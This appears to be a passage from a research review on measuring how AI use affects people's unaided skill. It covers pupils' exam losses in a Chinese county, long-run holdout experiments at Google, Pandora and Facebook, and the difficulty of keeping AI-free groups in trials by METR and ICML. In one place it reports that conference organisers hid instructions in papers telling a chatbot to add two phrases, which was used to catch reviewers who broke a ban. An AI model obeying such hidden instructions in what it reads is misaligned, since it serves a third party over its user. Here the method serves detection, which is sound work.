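AI progress is a bigger problem because chatbots can now read a screenshot of a graph, and AI agents that operate a web browser can draw the answer too. Students who use AI for both kinds of problem lose practice in both, but the comparison measures only the difference between the two losses. If unaided scores fell by 15 points on word problems and 10 on graph problems, the study would report a loss of 5. A repeat in a few years could find a smaller gap even if students were learning less overall. Rismanchian and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary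 between the two kinds of problem is moving.

Wang, Xia and Ye (2025), in *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics*, compared unsupervised homework with supervised exams in three courses at a university in China. In business calculus, homework scores still partly predicted exam scores. The link broke down in the more advanced courses, one of which depends heavily on picturing surfaces in three dimensions. Wang and colleagues conclude that visual content doesn't stop students from handing the work to AI. However, they had no data from before chatbots, so homework may always have been a poorer guide to exam scores in the harder courses.

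### A Chinese county with and without AI

*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) compared pupils who used AI with pupils who did not. In June 2025 the education bureau of a county in central China surveyed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of those enrolled, and asked when they had first used generative AI. Around 80% had used it by then. The bureau supplied the pupils' scores in monthly closed-book exams and weekly homework. Pupils collected and submitted homework through a digital platform, so the researchers could see how long each assignment took.

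Pupils who had not used AI by June 2025 ("never-users") served as the comparison group. For a pupil who started in March 2024, the researchers took the change in score since February 2024 and subtracted the average change among never-users over the same months. They repeated this for every starting month and averaged the results. The comparison group excludes pupils who started earlier because their scores may already have fallen, which would make a later starter's loss look smaller.

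Over the ten months before the users started using AI, their average exam scores were within about 0.2% of the never-users' scores and moved in parallel with them, but the two groups' scores diverged afterwards. The table gives the effects as a percentage of the average score among pupils not yet using AI.

| Measure | Could pupils use AI during it? | Effect on pupils who started using AI |
|---|---|---|
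| Homework score, after 6 to 10 months | Yes | +18% |
| Monthly exam score, after 6 to 10 months | No | −20% |
| High-school entrance exam, after two years or more | No | −24% |
| College entrance exam, after two years or more | No | −18% |

The time pupils spent on a homework assignment fell from 64 minutes to about 45.

This is the clearest case so far of an assisted measure rising while an unaided one falls, because the same pupils produced both measures over the same months. Homework shows the net gain of having AI, and exams show the baseline erosion. The two percentages can't be added to get the session gain, because homework and exams are different tasks. Parents who saw only the homework would have concluded that their child was learning more in less time.

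Homework scores even became a misleading guide to exam performance. Among pupils who did not use AI, those with better homework did better in exams, but among AI users with above-average homework scores, those with better homework tended to do worse.

The monthly exams mostly cover recently taught material, so the loss consists mainly of things the pupils never learned. When this happens to doctors, it is called never-skilling rather than deskilling. The scores of pupils who never used AI did not vary detectably with the share of their classmates who did, but this check would not detect a county-wide loss that affected users and non-users alike.

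### Why the entrance exams took two years to show the loss

The decline in monthly exam scores reached its full size about six months after a pupil started using AI. The decline in scores on entrance exams, which determine the high school or college a pupil can attend, took about two years to do so. Averaged over all AI users, including recent ones, the decline in entrance exam scores was only 5% to 7%.

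Strömberg and colleagues attribute the delay to what the entrance exams cover. The exams test several years of material, and a pupil who started using AI in January 2025 had learned most of it before then, so only that spring's lessons were at risk. A pupil who started in early 2023 had two years of poorly learned lessons by the time of the exam.

If this is right, a one-term trial could find a large loss on recent material and still miss most of the eventual loss in general knowledge. Entrance exams also matter a great deal to Chinese families, so low scores are unlikely to be due to a lack of effort on the day.

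However, the researchers inferred the delay in entrance-exam losses by comparing pupils who had started using AI at different times, not by following the same pupils for two years. Almost everyone took the exam only once, in June 2025. Pupils in the top third of exam scores started two to three months earlier than those in the bottom third, and also lost more once they used AI (24% against 16% on monthly exams). The loss could therefore appear to grow with time partly because pupils who tended to lose more also started earlier. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same pupils also took a monthly exam that June, and on that exam the loss had already reached its full size among those who had used AI for six months.

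With a single exam date, researchers also can't check whether the two groups' entrance scores had been moving in parallel. They can compare the groups' starting points, though, because the pupils finishing high school in 2025 had taken the earlier entrance exam in June 2022, before they had AI. Future users and never-users scored almost exactly the same on it.

### Pupils who hand over their homework

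The losses were concentrated among pupils who finished their homework implausibly fast. Pupils without AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment, so Strömberg and colleagues classed AI users who took less time as outsourcing their homework. Among pupils who had used AI for more than five months, 81% were in this group, and 50% took less than 45 minutes. They had very high homework scores and very low exam scores.

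AI users who took 50 to 65 minutes got better homework scores than non-users who spent the same time, and about the same exam scores. They had been roughly average pupils before they used AI. Strömberg and colleagues conclude that AI reduced the time most pupils spent learning, but not how much they learned per minute.

*The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay on the study, objects to reading this as reassurance. It argues that AI does its damage by letting pupils skip the work, so a comparison that holds study time constant removes the effect in question. The essay also quotes Strömberg as saying that, more than five months after starting, only four AI users spent over 65 minutes on their homework. The objection is sound if the question is what happens when pupils get unrestricted access. The 50-to-65-minute group, about a fifth of the longer-term users, is still relevant to whether a pupil who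 keeps working can use AI safely. But pupils chose how long to work. Those who kept at it may have had stricter parents or known better how to study with AI, so making the others sit at their desks for an hour might not help them.

EdexLive's *Stanford University review questions AI's role in student learning* (2026) describes similar findings from a review of 52 causal studies. Students who had AI do their work could struggle later without it. Results were better, though inconsistent, when students used AI for explanations, practice or feedback.

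The 20% fall in exam scores seems large for the amount of homework time lost, which Strömberg and colleagues estimate at 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5% to 6% of all study time. They suggest that practising problems teaches more per hour than other kinds of study, and that pupils who outsource their weekend homework probably outsource other tasks too. Pupils who have not understood last week's material may also learn less from this week's lessons. These explanations are plausible, but the data can't confirm them.

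### Is the effect too large?

The fall in monthly exam scores was 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil down to about the 8th percentile. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* calls this extraordinarily large by the standards of education research. For comparison, it cites a trial of AI-based tutoring in Nigeria that raised scores by 0.31 standard deviations.

The 1.4 is large partly because it refers to a pupil's average over seven to nine subjects. Averages vary less between pupils than scores in a single subject do, so dividing the loss by this smaller spread gives a larger number. In mathematics alone, the loss was 0.84 standard deviations, which would still take an average pupil to about the 20th percentile and is more than four times the 0.19 in the Turkish school trial.

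Measured in standard deviations, the losses in the two studies differ greatly, which may be partly because the Chinese pupils used AI for months rather than a few sessions. Strömberg and colleagues prefer to compare percentages, and by that measure their 20% is close to the 17% in Turkey. But a percentage of the average score depends on how hard the exam is, so standard deviations are the better guide here. Marks in the Turkish trial were so low that 17% was only about 5 marks out of 100. On an exam with an average of 70, the same 5 marks would be a loss of 7%.

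Alternatively, something else may have both led pupils to start using AI and lowered their scores. The World Bank gives the example of a child whose parents leave to find work in another part of China. With nobody at home to help, the child may turn to a chatbot while falling behind for other reasons. Parallel scores in the months before would not rule this out, because the other cause and the AI use would begin together.

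Strömberg and colleagues reply that such shocks should also hit pupils who don't use AI, and that only five of these pupils had a fall of more than 20% over six months. This reply is weaker if pupils who suffer a shock take up AI and so leave the non-user group, but few pupils used AI in 2022 and 2023, so most of those with trouble at home would have stayed in the group in those years. The World Bank concludes that shocks probably played a minor role and that the true effect may be somewhat smaller than the estimate.

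Heavier use was also associated with larger losses. Pupils who reported using AI for up to an hour a week lost 5% on monthly exams, while those who reported five hours or more lost 30%. This pattern is consistent with AI causing the decline, but it could also arise if pupils who are giving up on school use AI most.

### Doubtful starting dates

The calculation depends on when each pupil started using AI. The only source for those dates is what pupils reported in June 2025, sometimes more than two years after they started. Teachers told them to look up the registration dates in their apps, but nobody verified that they did.

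Random errors in the dates would blur the results. Strömberg and colleagues point out that if pupils had given dates that were too late, their scores would have started to fall before the reported date, which did not happen. If pupils had given dates that were too early, the decline would look more gradual than it was. Neither argument covers pupils who dated the start of their AI use by when their marks began to slip. Such errors would create a sharp break at the reported date with no earlier decline, which is the pattern the researchers found. They are unlikely to have produced the entire effect, but they could have inflated it.

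The earliest start dates are the most doubtful. The estimated loss five months after starting was largest in early 2023, at around 25%, but those pupils would have started in September or October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Even after its release, pupils in mainland China could reach it only by getting around a ban. Weaker text generators were available, but they seem unlikely to have harmed learning more than the far better tools of 2025. Either many of these dates are wrong or something other than AI lowered the scores.

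Few pupils reported starting that early, so the main estimate for monthly exams depends mostly on later starters. The entrance-exam losses of 18% and 24% depend more on early start dates, because they come from pupils who reported at least two years of AI use by June 2025, which means starting by June 2023. Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots among the pupils, did not launch until August 2023. The two-year delay is reasonable to expect given what the exams cover, but the estimated size of the final loss depends on the least reliable dates in the study.

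The same problem affects the evidence that pupils or teachers are adapting. The loss five months after starting shrank from around 25% in early 2023 to 16% in June 2025. Better tools or different kinds of pupil could explain this, so Strömberg and colleagues also followed a fixed group throughout. Its loss shrank by about as much, which suggests that pupils learned to use AI less harmfully or that teachers changed how they taught. But the pupils in this group all said they started in October 2022. Repeating the analysis without anyone who reported starting before mid-2023 would show whether the improvement is real.

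Account records from the AI companies could show when pupils used AI, at least for those who agreed to share them. Failing that, a survey could ask pupils every month whether they had used AI, so they would not have to remember years later.

### A measure that mixes the two

 

*Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026) uses difference-in-differences to compare courses that are more and less susceptible to AI. It finds no clear effect on average final grades, and the estimate changes with how the analysis treats the pandemic's lingering influence. But a final grade often combines coursework students can do with AI and exams they take without it, so a gain in one can hide a loss in the other. In the Chinese county, a grade weighting homework and monthly exams equally would have fallen by only about 1%, even though exam scores fell by 20%.

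## Long-running holdout groups on online platforms

Pupils in the Chinese county chose whether to use AI, and researchers had to rely on the pupils' memories of when they started. A company that runs an online service can avoid both problems by assigning a feature at random and recording what each account received and when. Some companies have kept randomly chosen users without a feature for years. Most of the examples here involve ads, because the best published long-run evidence is about advertising.

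### How a company keeps a holdout

Companies test most changes with an A/B test, in which one random group of users gets the new version and another keeps the old one. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the experience of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year. A typical experiment lasts three days to three months. At least seven platforms have tested a single feature for three months or more.

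A persistent holdout continues after the company has launched the feature for everyone else. Companies usually assign accounts using a hash, a fixed formula that turns an account's ID number and a code unique to the experiment into an effectively random number. If the number falls in a certain range, the account joins the holdout. The formula gives the same result each time, so people stay in their group for as long as they keep the account. It also assigns new accounts to a group as soon as they are opened.

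What a holdout measures depends on when the company assigns people to it, as well as how. A holdout that starts at sign-up contains people who have never had the feature. If the company instead picks from existing users, many will already have had the feature, and the experiment measures the effect of losing it.

To keep a holdout, engineers have to maintain an old version of the product alongside the current one, and the people in the holdout miss out on improvements. Companies therefore keep these groups small, although 0.5% of a service with 2.9 billion users is still more than 14 million people.

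### What a two-week test can miss

People's early reactions to a change can fade as they get used to it. In a test on Microsoft's news site, clicks on a button rose by 28% when it was changed to open the Mail app instead of the email service Outlook.com. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021) report in *Novelty and Primacy* that the increase shrank rapidly from day to day. They believe that people looking for Outlook.com kept clicking in confusion until they learned that the button had changed. Microsoft stopped the test early to avoid annoying its users.

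Effects seem to change direction only rarely. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 tests at Netflix, in which the results after two weeks and after two months would have led to the same launch decision 95% of the time. But some reversals take longer than two months to appear. Facebook once removed several quality filters, including one against clickbait, from the feeds of a random group. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. Facebook also stopped sending some users its less relevant notifications. They spent less time on the service at first, but after a year they spent more than the control group.

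Most specialists at the workshop did not consider reversals a common problem. They expected reversals mainly after changes to the quality of content, aggressive charging in games and some pricing tests. The evidence for this view is patchy, because companies usually end a test early if the first results are very good or very bad, and so never learn what would have happened later.

### Google's post-period

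People who see many poor ads may learn to ignore ads in general, an effect Google's researchers call ads blindness. Good ads may have the opposite effect, which they call sightedness. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured both on its search pages.

Running an A/B test for longer does not isolate this learning. If one group sees more ads than the other, the difference in clicks combines the effect of today's ads with any change in the users. That change is usually much smaller, and seasons and software updates can easily hide it. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, an article about the same work, the three researchers say they found it "basically impossible" to correct for this with statistical models.

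After showing the groups different ads for months, Google added a post-period in which both groups saw the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what users had seen before. Google also compared the groups under identical conditions before the test to check that they were comparable at the start.

This is effectively a withdrawal test. As in the laboratory experiments, the difference between the groups during the main test corresponds to the net gain, and the difference in the post-period corresponds to baseline erosion.

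A post-period won't always reveal a lasting change. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports an experiment in which Spotify gave some users personalised podcast recommendations. The recommendations greatly changed what people listened to, but the effects quickly shrank after the experiment, and some vanished. The users seem to have been following the recommendations without acquiring new tastes.

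The method's main drawback is that it gives no results until the test ends, which can take months. Users may also start to unlearn their new habits during the post-period, so its length can change the measured effect.

### Comparing long-exposed users with newcomers

Google's second method measures learning while it happens. Its name, cookie-cookie-day, comes from the cookie, a small file that a website stores in a browser to recognise it on later visits. One group of cookies gets version B every day. Each day, Google also draws a fresh random group from a large pool that normally gets version A, and gives it version B for that day only. Both groups then see the same version on the same day, but only one has had time to learn from it:

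learned change on day *t* = average for users who have had B since the start − average for users who have B only on day *t*

Suppose version B shows more ads. This hypothetical table gives clicks on ads per 1,000 searches.

| | First day, in September | Three months later, in December |
|---|---|---|
| Version A throughout | 80 | 88 |
| Version B throughout | 100 | 106 |
| Version B for that day only | 100 | 112 |

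The learned change in December is 106 − 112 = −6, so long-exposed users click about 5% less than newcomers who see the same ads. Someone who followed only the group that had version B throughout would have seen clicks rise from 100 to 106 and missed the learned change.

A difference-in-differences calculation is more accurate but still underestimates the learning. Clicks rose by 6 in the group with version B throughout and by 8 in the group with version A, which gives a learned change of −2. The calculation assumes that the immediate effect of the extra ads stayed the same, but in the example it grew from 20 clicks to 24, perhaps because advertisers fill more of the available slots before Christmas. This growth offset two thirds of the learned change.

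Sadeghi and colleagues nevertheless recommend difference-in-differences for routine use at Microsoft. It needs no special groups, and they consider large seasonal distortions rare. It is also more precise, because it compares the same users over time and doesn't divide them into many small groups. By their formulas, a 14-group version of Google's design has seven times the variance of an ordinary two-group test with the same total number of people, if each person's behaviour in two periods has a correlation of 0.5. Their choice makes sense for a button or a welcome page but is riskier for advertising, where the number and quality of ads depend on what advertisers are buying that week.

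### What Google learned and changed

Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. Users' readiness to click changed quickly at first, then more slowly as it approached a new level. Whether it rose or fell depended on the quality of the ads they had seen, including how relevant the ads were and how good the advertiser's page was.

In 2011, Google changed the auction that decides which ads appear, giving more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on phones by about half over two years. The researchers say this was good for both users and the business. Internal slides from Google (2023), published as evidence in a US court case, describe another set of changes that sharply reduced ads. Google lost a lot of revenue at first and took several months to recover it, so a two-week test would have produced strong evidence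 against the changes.

These accounts come from Google itself. Each long-term study usually took about three months, so the company had few results to base its predictions on, and the researchers found the effects of page design changes much harder to predict than those of ad quality changes. They considered whether a fault in the experiment, such as a peculiarity of cookies that survive for months, could explain the apparent learning. They argue that such a fault would be unlikely to correlate so well with ad quality, which is a good reason to believe that users really had changed.

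### Twenty-one months of ads on Pandora

On Pandora, an American music-streaming service, the effect of ads took more than a year to develop fully. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with almost 35 million listeners between June 2014 and April 2016. Nine groups, each with 1% of listeners, had different numbers of ad breaks per hour and ads per break, while another 10% kept the usual schedule.

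Pandora could not always sell every ad slot, and it varied the ads only in its phone apps. The groups therefore differed less than planned. The group assigned the fewest ads heard an average of 2.7 an hour, and the group assigned the most heard 5.0. In the final month, the group with the most ads listened for 2.9% fewer hours than the control group, and the group with the fewest listened for 1.8% more. Each additional ad per hour reduced listening by about 2.1%.

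The gaps between the groups widened for 12 to 15 months, then stabilized. A 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02% early in the experiment and by 0.07% by the end. Goli and colleagues conclude that a test lasting only a month or two could have understated the long-run effect by a factor of three. They suggest that listeners need time to notice a change in the number of ads, and that the habit of listening to the service weakens slowly.

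The researchers took these measurements while the groups were still hearing different numbers of ads, so the results can't show whether the group that heard the most ads would have gone back to its old habits if the extra ads had stopped. A post-period could have shown this.

*Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users over 18 months. The effect on listening again took over a year to settle, but the effect on paid subscriptions settled in less than six months. A test can therefore be long enough to measure one outcome but too short to measure another.

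Goli and colleagues also estimated the effects without using the random assignment, from ordinary differences in how many ads people heard. Several standard methods, including some that followed the same listeners over time, implied that more ads would lead to fewer subscriptions to the ad-free version. In the experiment, more ads led to more subscriptions. This shows that careful adjustment can leave even the direction of an effect in doubt, though it doesn't prove that the school comparisons are wrong.

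### Nine years without ads on Facebook

Facebook's holdout has lasted far longer. Since 2013, the company has randomly assigned some people, when they open an account, to a group that sees no ads except in a few places, such as some videos. The group made up 0.5% of all users in 2022, and its members don't know they are in it.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, surveyed 53,166 people from both groups in 13 countries in spring 2022. They asked each person whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a randomly chosen sum between $5 and $100. Each answer had a 2% chance of becoming a real offer.

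| | Users with ads | Users without ads |
|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 39,717 | 13,449 |
| Median payment to give up Facebook for a month | $31.04 | $31.95 |
| Time on Facebook in the previous week (no-ads group = 100) | 90.6 | 100 |

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in valuations runs from $3.06 lower with ads to $1.25 higher. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that their study had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $3.18. The result is therefore good evidence that ads do not greatly reduce how much the typical active user would need to be paid to leave. The data are equally consistent with no dislike of ads and with a small dislike, worth a dollar or two a month.

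This result is weaker evidence that ads do users no harm. Ads could make some people worse off and help others find things they want, leaving the median valuation unchanged. In a slide presentation of the study, Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that 19% of people would leave for less than $5, while 24% would want more than $100. A change in either group might not move the median. As with AI assistants, the amount people would want for quitting can also stay high even when a product has done them little good.

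The survey also excludes people who had already left Facebook, since it represents only those who had used it in the previous month. If ads had driven away the users who disliked them most, the remaining users would be unusually tolerant of ads. Collis and colleagues reply that the two groups had held their accounts for similar lengths of time, so ads probably did not cause many extra departures. That check would work well if people left after years of irritation, but it could miss those who left in their first few weeks. Counting how many of the accounts originally assigned to each group were still active would be a more direct check.

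A study's conclusion can depend heavily on the choice of measure. Judged only by the 9.4% difference in time, ads seem to make Facebook less attractive, as they did Pandora. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that ads may instead simply lead people to other websites, and they don't consider time a good measure of how much users benefit. Five of the seven researchers worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, during the research, and the study did not test other amounts of advertising or less personalised ads.

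### When the company loses track of people

A long experiment works only if people stay in their assigned group. Someone who clears their cookies or buys a new phone can look like a new user, and the company may then assign them to the other group. People who use several devices may be in both groups on the same day.

Coey and Bailey (2016), in *People and Cookies*, explain why randomizing cookies instead of people makes effects look too small. Suppose a person has three cookies, and extra ads on any one of them reduce that person's clicking across all devices by 1%. Extra ads on all three would reduce clicking by 3%. But the experiment assigns each cookie separately at random, so the other two are just as likely to receive extra ads whichever group the first is in. Comparing the two groups of cookies therefore shows a difference of only 1%.

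Using Facebook data that linked cookies to people, Coey and Bailey estimated that experiments based on cookies understate advertising's effects by a factor of about three. Such experiments also need two to three times as many people to detect an effect. Assigning accounts instead of cookies, as Pandora and Facebook did, avoids much of the problem, though some people have more than one account.

Researchers can limit the analysis to cookies that have existed since the start, but people who never clear their cookies may not be typical.

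### Averages that leave out those who left

Even with perfect records, a company can get biased results if it averages only over the people who are still active. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) lists this survivor bias among the main dangers of long tests at Microsoft.

In a hypothetical example, a streaming service has two groups of 1,000 listeners. In each group, half listen for 2 hours a week and half for 10. One group then gets more ads, which drive away 200 of its lighter listeners and make the rest of that group listen 5% less.

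| | Usual ads | More ads |
|---|---|---|
| Still listening | 1,000 | 800 |
| Total hours a week | 6,000 | 5,320 |
| Hours per active listener | 6.0 | 6.65 |
| Hours per person originally assigned | 6.0 | 5.32 |

Average listening per active listener has risen by 11%, even though every listener who stayed now listens less. Averaging over everyone originally assigned correctly shows that listening fell by 11%.

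In the Pandora experiment, only 41% of people listened at all in the final month. Goli and colleagues counted the rest as listening for zero hours. They found that 40% of the fall in listening came from people who had stopped altogether, 42% from people listening on fewer days, and only 18% from people listening for less time on the days they listened. An analysis of only how long active users listened on those days would have missed most of the effect.

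Counting people who have left as zero works for clicks and hours, because they produce none, but not for test scores or opinions. Someone who stops using a service still has skills, and the company can measure those skills only by finding and testing that person.

Short tests also underrepresent people who visit rarely, a problem Sigerson and colleagues call activity bias. A one-week test is certain to include someone who visits every day, but has less than a one-in-four chance of including someone who visits on one random day a month. This can matter a great deal if frequent and occasional users respond differently.

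### A product that keeps changing

The difference between the two groups reflects nine years of changes to Facebook's ads, from 2013 to 2022, and which changes people experienced depended on when they joined. Sigerson and colleagues point out that products can change even when engineers don't modify them, because recommendation systems keep learning from new data.

A company could freeze the product for both groups, but it would then learn about a version that nobody else uses. If it freezes the product only for the holdout group, the comparison measures the combined effect of every later update and can't separate the effect of each one. A practical compromise is to keep one holdout group for the whole period and run shorter tests of individual updates, though the effects measured in those tests may not add up to the total effect.

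### Predicting the long run from shorter tests

Few companies want to wait a year for an answer, so many try to predict long-run effects from early data. They often use a surrogate, which is a short-run measure, or a combination of them, used in place of the long-run result. The simplest surrogate is the early effect on the same outcome, such as the effect on first-week visits when predicting the effect on visits after six months. According to Sigerson and colleagues, more elaborate formulas often do no better, although companies mostly judge a surrogate by whether it leads to the right decision. A formula can lead to the right decision and still get the size of the effect badly wrong.

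A surrogate can also fail when a company starts to act on it. People who visit in their first week may be more likely to stay for months, mainly because they like the service. A company could increase early visits by sending everyone a reminder on the seventh day without making them like the service more. Past experiments are a better basis for a surrogate than ordinary usage data because they show what happened when a company changed something. But a company needs at least as many long experiments as there are measures in the surrogate's formula, and few have enough.

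In *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026) try to estimate user learning more precisely from tests lasting two weeks or less. They build on Google's comparison between long-exposed users and newcomers. Because users join a test on different days, the same amount of learning can be measured more than once. On day 10, people who joined on day 1 have had nine days to learn, and on day 12 the same is true of people who joined on day 3. Simionato and colleagues compare each of these groups with that day's newcomers, then average the results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In simulations based on the clicks of 41,768 users, this made confidence intervals half as wide as those from Google's method.

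They also estimate how quickly people leave. In one simulated case, extra ads raised clicks by 0.32 per user in the first week, and the predicted long-run effect among users who stayed was close to zero (0.02). But when the researchers included users the ads had driven away, predicted total clicks over users' remaining time on the service fell by 0.70 per user.

Both predictions rely on fitting a curve to the first days and extending it far into the future. The simulations could not test that step properly, because the researchers generated the effects from the same family of exponential curves that they then fitted. Real effects may follow a different path or start late. Even if an effect does build up exponentially and is 95% complete after a year, it has reached only about 11% of its final size after two weeks, and random variation could easily hide that much. Sigerson and colleagues conclude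 that there is "simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment".

### What these companies did not measure

Google measured whether people clicked on ads, but not how well they could find a product or a plumber without the ads. Pandora could tell from its listening records which listeners had left, but not whether they had moved to a rival, gone back to their own music collections or stopped listening to music. Facebook's survey put a monetary value on a month without Facebook, but did not test how people would keep in touch with friends during that month.

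These were reasonable choices for companies that wanted to know how many ads to show. But even nine years of such data would not reveal a loss of skill, because the companies recorded what users did on their services and what users said those services were worth. To measure unaided performance, a company would have to give both groups, including people who no longer use its product, the same task outside that product.

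## Whether a comparison group can be kept free of AI

An AI provider can withhold only its own assistant, so anyone in its holdout group can still use a rival's. Facebook did not have this problem when it kept ads from half a percent of its users for nine years, because nobody else could put ads in their feeds. Researchers can ask people to give up AI altogether, but many now refuse.

### Developers who would not work without AI

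METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem in a trial of how fast programmers work. METR (2026) reported in February that the trial, which began in August 2025, covered 57 open-source developers and more than 800 tasks from their own projects. Developers described each task in advance, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on it, and the developers recorded how long it took.

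In METR's previous trial, with data from February to June 2025, AI made experienced developers 19% slower. In the new trial, the ten developers who returned took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable for estimating the true effect.

| What happened | Likely effect on the estimated time saving |
|---|---|
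| More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI | Too small, because those who expect most from AI are missing |
| Between 30% and 50% of developers kept back some tasks they did not want to do without AI | Too small, because the tasks where AI helps most are missing |
| Some developers finished fewer of their no-AI tasks, and one finished none | Probably too small, if the slowest unaided work went unfinished |
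| Developers ran AI agents on one task while working on another | Unclear, because the recorded hours are unreliable |
| Developers chose different tasks, or produced work of different quality, when they had AI | Unclear, because hours saved no longer match value gained |

Leaving out a few tasks can greatly change the measured time saving from AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose a developer has one task like that and nine that take 2 hours without AI and 1.8 with it. Over all ten, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 18.2, a saving of 52%. If the developer doesn't submit the 20-hour task, the measured saving is 10%.

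METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so some developers may have stayed away because of the money. METR's interviews and surveys suggest that developers stayed away mainly because they expected more from AI, but the two changes happened at the same time, so the trial can't separate their effects. Developers held back tasks even at the higher rate. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in the first trial describes holding back work that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

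METR measured speed, not skill. Its comparison gives the session gain in hours, because the same developers did tasks with and without AI and were free to use AI outside the unaided tasks. If the developer who needs 20 hours without AI would have needed only 12 had they never used it, then 8 of the 18 hours saved are baseline erosion, but METR would count all 18 as a benefit.

METR is considering several new designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to take part, and assigning fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing which ones to submit. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would make it harder for developers to withhold individual tasks, but METR expects even more people to refuse, and the results would be less precise. Only this last design could reveal a change in skill, and only if it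 ran for long enough and ended with a test without AI.

The other options, such as questionnaires and records of developers' work, need no group without AI. A November 2026 METR report on Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, also did without such a group by comparing the company with its own past. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR used internal data and interviews to estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. In informal polls, staff put their personal speed-up as high as 12 times, which METR called very weak evidence. These estimates don't measure how well staff would now work without AI.

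### How mixed groups shrink the result

People who do agree to go without AI may use it anyway. If using AI has the same effect on everyone who uses it, then:

measured difference = effect of use × (share using AI in the AI group − share using AI in the no-AI group)

Suppose regular AI use lowers unaided scores by 10 points, and 90% of the AI group and 60% of the no-AI group use AI regularly. The measured difference between the groups is then −10 × (0.9 − 0.6), or −3 points.

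If the difference between groups shrinks from 10 points to 3, a trial needs (10/3)², or about 11, times as many people to detect it, because the required sample grows with the square of the shrinkage. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial needs about 63 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, and about 700 in each group for the same chance of detecting a 3-point difference.

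Two recent trials give an idea of how much mixing happens in practice. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve online, with or without an AI assistant. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, studied reviewers for ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Some reviewers were banned from using AI, and others could use it for limited purposes, such as understanding a paper or polishing their prose. The rule was assigned at random for 1,920 reviewers who would accept either one.

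| Trial | Used AI when allowed | Used AI when forbidden | Sample needed, compared with perfect separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor and Reyes, supervised laboratory | Just over two thirds | Almost none | 2 times |
| Cruces and colleagues, online | 84% | 13% | 2 times |
| Kim and colleagues, reviewers' own answers | 91.5% | 22.5% | 2 times |
| Kim and colleagues, text detector | 65% | 52% | 60 times |

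The supervised laboratory study separated AI users from non-users no better than the online trial did, because a third of the students allowed to use AI didn't use it. People who ignore an assistant they were given reduce the difference in AI use between the groups as much as people who secretly use one.

The two rows for the conference differ widely because neither measure is reliable. The survey was anonymous and voluntary, covered all reviewers rather than only the randomised ones, and excluded anyone the organisers had caught. The detector checked only the finished review, so it would miss someone who had a chatbot explain the paper and then wrote alone, and such detectors often mistake polished human writing for AI text. The organisers also hid instructions in the papers that told a chatbot to include two randomly chosen phrases in its answer, which caught about 1.5% of the roughly 53,000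 reviews written under the ban. The estimated share of rule-breakers is 1.5%, 22.5% or about half, depending on the method.

### Adjusting for who actually used AI

Researchers usually begin by comparing everyone in one assigned group with everyone in the other, whether or not they followed their assignment. This analysis by assigned group keeps the comparison fair because people were assigned at random. It measures the effect of allowing or forbidding AI, which may be what a school or employer wants to know, but it usually understates the effect of using AI.

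Excluding people in the no-AI group who used AI can bias the comparison. If the weakest people in that group are the likeliest to cheat, removing them raises the group's average and exaggerates the loss among AI users. The uneven exclusions in the first fraction experiment had the same effect. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of trials that measure how AI affects people's performance. The interviewees' suggestions included removing violators, or offering an amnesty in which participants admit to using AI and researchers then exclude their data. Both carry this risk, so an amnesty is more useful for learning how many people broke the rule.

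Researchers can use that number to adjust the result without excluding anyone. They divide the measured difference by the difference in use, so in the example −3 ÷ 0.3 gives back the true −10. The calculation depends on several assumptions besides random assignment:

- The rule affects scores only by changing whether people use AI. This fails if people who resent the ban try less hard. It also fails if the ban makes some people cut down without stopping, because the calculation credits their improvement to the few who stopped.
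- Nobody does the reverse of what the rule asks, for example by using AI only because it is forbidden.
- One person's assignment doesn't affect another person's score.
- The figures for use are accurate. If 60% of the no-AI group use AI but only 30% admit it, researchers will divide −3 by 0.6 and report a loss of 5 points.

Even if all of this holds, the estimate applies to only some of the participants. In the example, 60% of people would use AI under either rule and 10% under neither. The −10 is the average effect on the other 30%, whose use depends on the rule. The estimate leaves out people who can't stop using AI even when asked to, and they may have lost the most skill.

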